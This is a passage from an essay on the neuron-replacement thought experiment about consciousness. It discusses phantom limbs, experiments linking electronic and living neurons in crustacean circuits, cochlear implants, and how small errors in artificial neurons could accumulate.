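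For support, Bekkers and Ciaunica turn to artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and people who use a prosthesis describe it as unnatural at first. Amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only after an experimenter touches it in time with touches they feel on their own body. Bekkers and Ciaunica call this a mild analogue of brain replacement, but the analogy may be even weaker than that. An artificial arm sends the brain very different signals from a living one, which could explain why it feels strange, whereas the chips in the thought experiment send the same signals as the neurons they replace.

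They also say their view could be refuted, because a patient who behaved as before and reported no change after complete replacement would count against it. But they hold that behaviour would remain perfect, and speech is behaviour, so they should expect the patient to report no change. If patients did report that their thoughts felt foreign, that would suggest the chips had changed how their brains functioned. The patients would then no longer be isomorphs of their former selves, and Chalmers's principle wouldn't apply to them.

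### Living circuits with electronic neurons

Researchers have built small circuits in which living and artificial neurons exchange signals. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, call such systems neurobiohybrids and regard dynamic clamp as the first major step towards them.

The stomach circuits of lobsters and crabs suit this work well, because they have few neurons and an easily recognised rhythm. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron that imitated the firing of cells in a spiny lobster's pyloric circuit. It was a simple analogue device with no separate part for each type of ion channel. They connected it to living neurons through an artificial version of an electrical synapse, which passes a current proportional to the difference in voltage between two cells:

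I = g(V₁ − V₂)

The experimenters could change the strength of the connection, g, and even make it negative, so that the cells pushed each other's voltages apart. They then connected the electronic neuron to living neurons that they had isolated from the rest of the circuit and that no longer produced a normal rhythm. The characteristic rhythm of bursts returned, even when the electronic neuron's own firing was irregular, so the device was not simply imposing a regular beat on the living cells.

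Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Eve Marder reported a related experiment on crab neurons in 2010. They used dynamic clamp to connect one living neuron to one simulated neuron, so that each inhibited the other. They tested each living neuron in 49 circuits, combining seven strengths of connection with seven strengths of an added current. The living neurons' electrical properties varied twofold to sevenfold within each cell type, but each neuron could produce similar circuit activity at some of the settings. A replacement may therefore need tuning to the particular neurons around it, even when it replaces a familiar type of neuron.

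In both experiments, the researchers recorded voltages with electrodes and examined the pattern of firing. They did not measure experience, and nobody knows whether a crustacean's stomach circuit contributes to any experience. The results are good evidence that an artificial neuron can contribute to a rhythm. But a restored rhythm, like the restored firing in the dynamic clamp experiments, is only weak evidence of a close match.

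Patients with implants can at least describe what they experience. A cochlear implant, which Vassanelli and Mahmud also count as a neurobiohybrid, turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. It does roughly the job of the ear's sensory cells, and people who have one report hearing. This is good evidence that an electronic part can contribute to experience. But the neurons that receive its signals are all alive, so we can't tell from this whether the brain itself could be electronic.

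Going much further would require better connections between neurons and devices. Vassanelli and Mahmud explain that dynamic clamp relies on electrodes inside cells, which makes it unsuitable for long experiments or large networks. Implanted electrodes can reach more neurons, but they damage tissue, and scar-like tissue commonly forms around them. In 2016, no one could both record from and stimulate hundreds to thousands of neurons at a resolution of micrometres. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even a device that exchanged signals with 10,000 of them would reach about one in nine million.

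### Small errors in many parts

Every brain in Chalmers's series has exactly the same organisation as the first, but real devices match only to a certain accuracy, and their errors can add up. If one device is within 1 per cent of a channel and a second device is within 1 per cent of the first, the second may differ from the channel by about 2 per cent. Engineers who compared each brain only with the previous one could approve every replacement and still end up with a brain very different from the first.

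Comparing each device with the original part is safer, but errors can still build up because neurons affect one another. The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a network has a million neurons, and that each artificial neuron fires 1 per cent more often than the original would with the same inputs. Suppose also that when a neuron's inputs fire 1 per cent more often on average, the neuron fires 0.9 per cent more often. If p is the fraction of neurons that engineers have replaced, the average excess in firing, x, satisfies

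x = 0.01p + 0.9x

so x is 0.1p. Feedback has made the error ten times as large as it would otherwise be.

If each device's 1 per cent error is instead equally likely to be upward or downward, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error after n replacements is 10 × 0.01 × √n / 1,000,000.

| Neurons replaced | Excess firing if all errors are upward | Typical error if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
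| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

With upward errors, no single replacement has a detectable effect, yet the finished network fires 10 per cent too often. Devices of the same design are likely to share the same faults, so this column may be more realistic. The result is also sensitive to the strength of the feedback. If that were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the network would fire twice as often as it should. Real brains have ways of correcting such errors, but they also have tipping points, as crab circuits do when they get too warm.

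These errors matter because the fading argument depends on function staying the same while experience fades. If the errors made a patient drowsy or confused, her experience could fade along with her functioning, as it does when people fall asleep. That would be plausible, and it wouldn't show whether silicon can support experience. To prevent it, engineers would have to check the whole brain repeatedly and readjust the devices. They would no longer have the original brain for comparison, and it would have changed over time even without the replacements, so they would have to decide how much change counts as normal.
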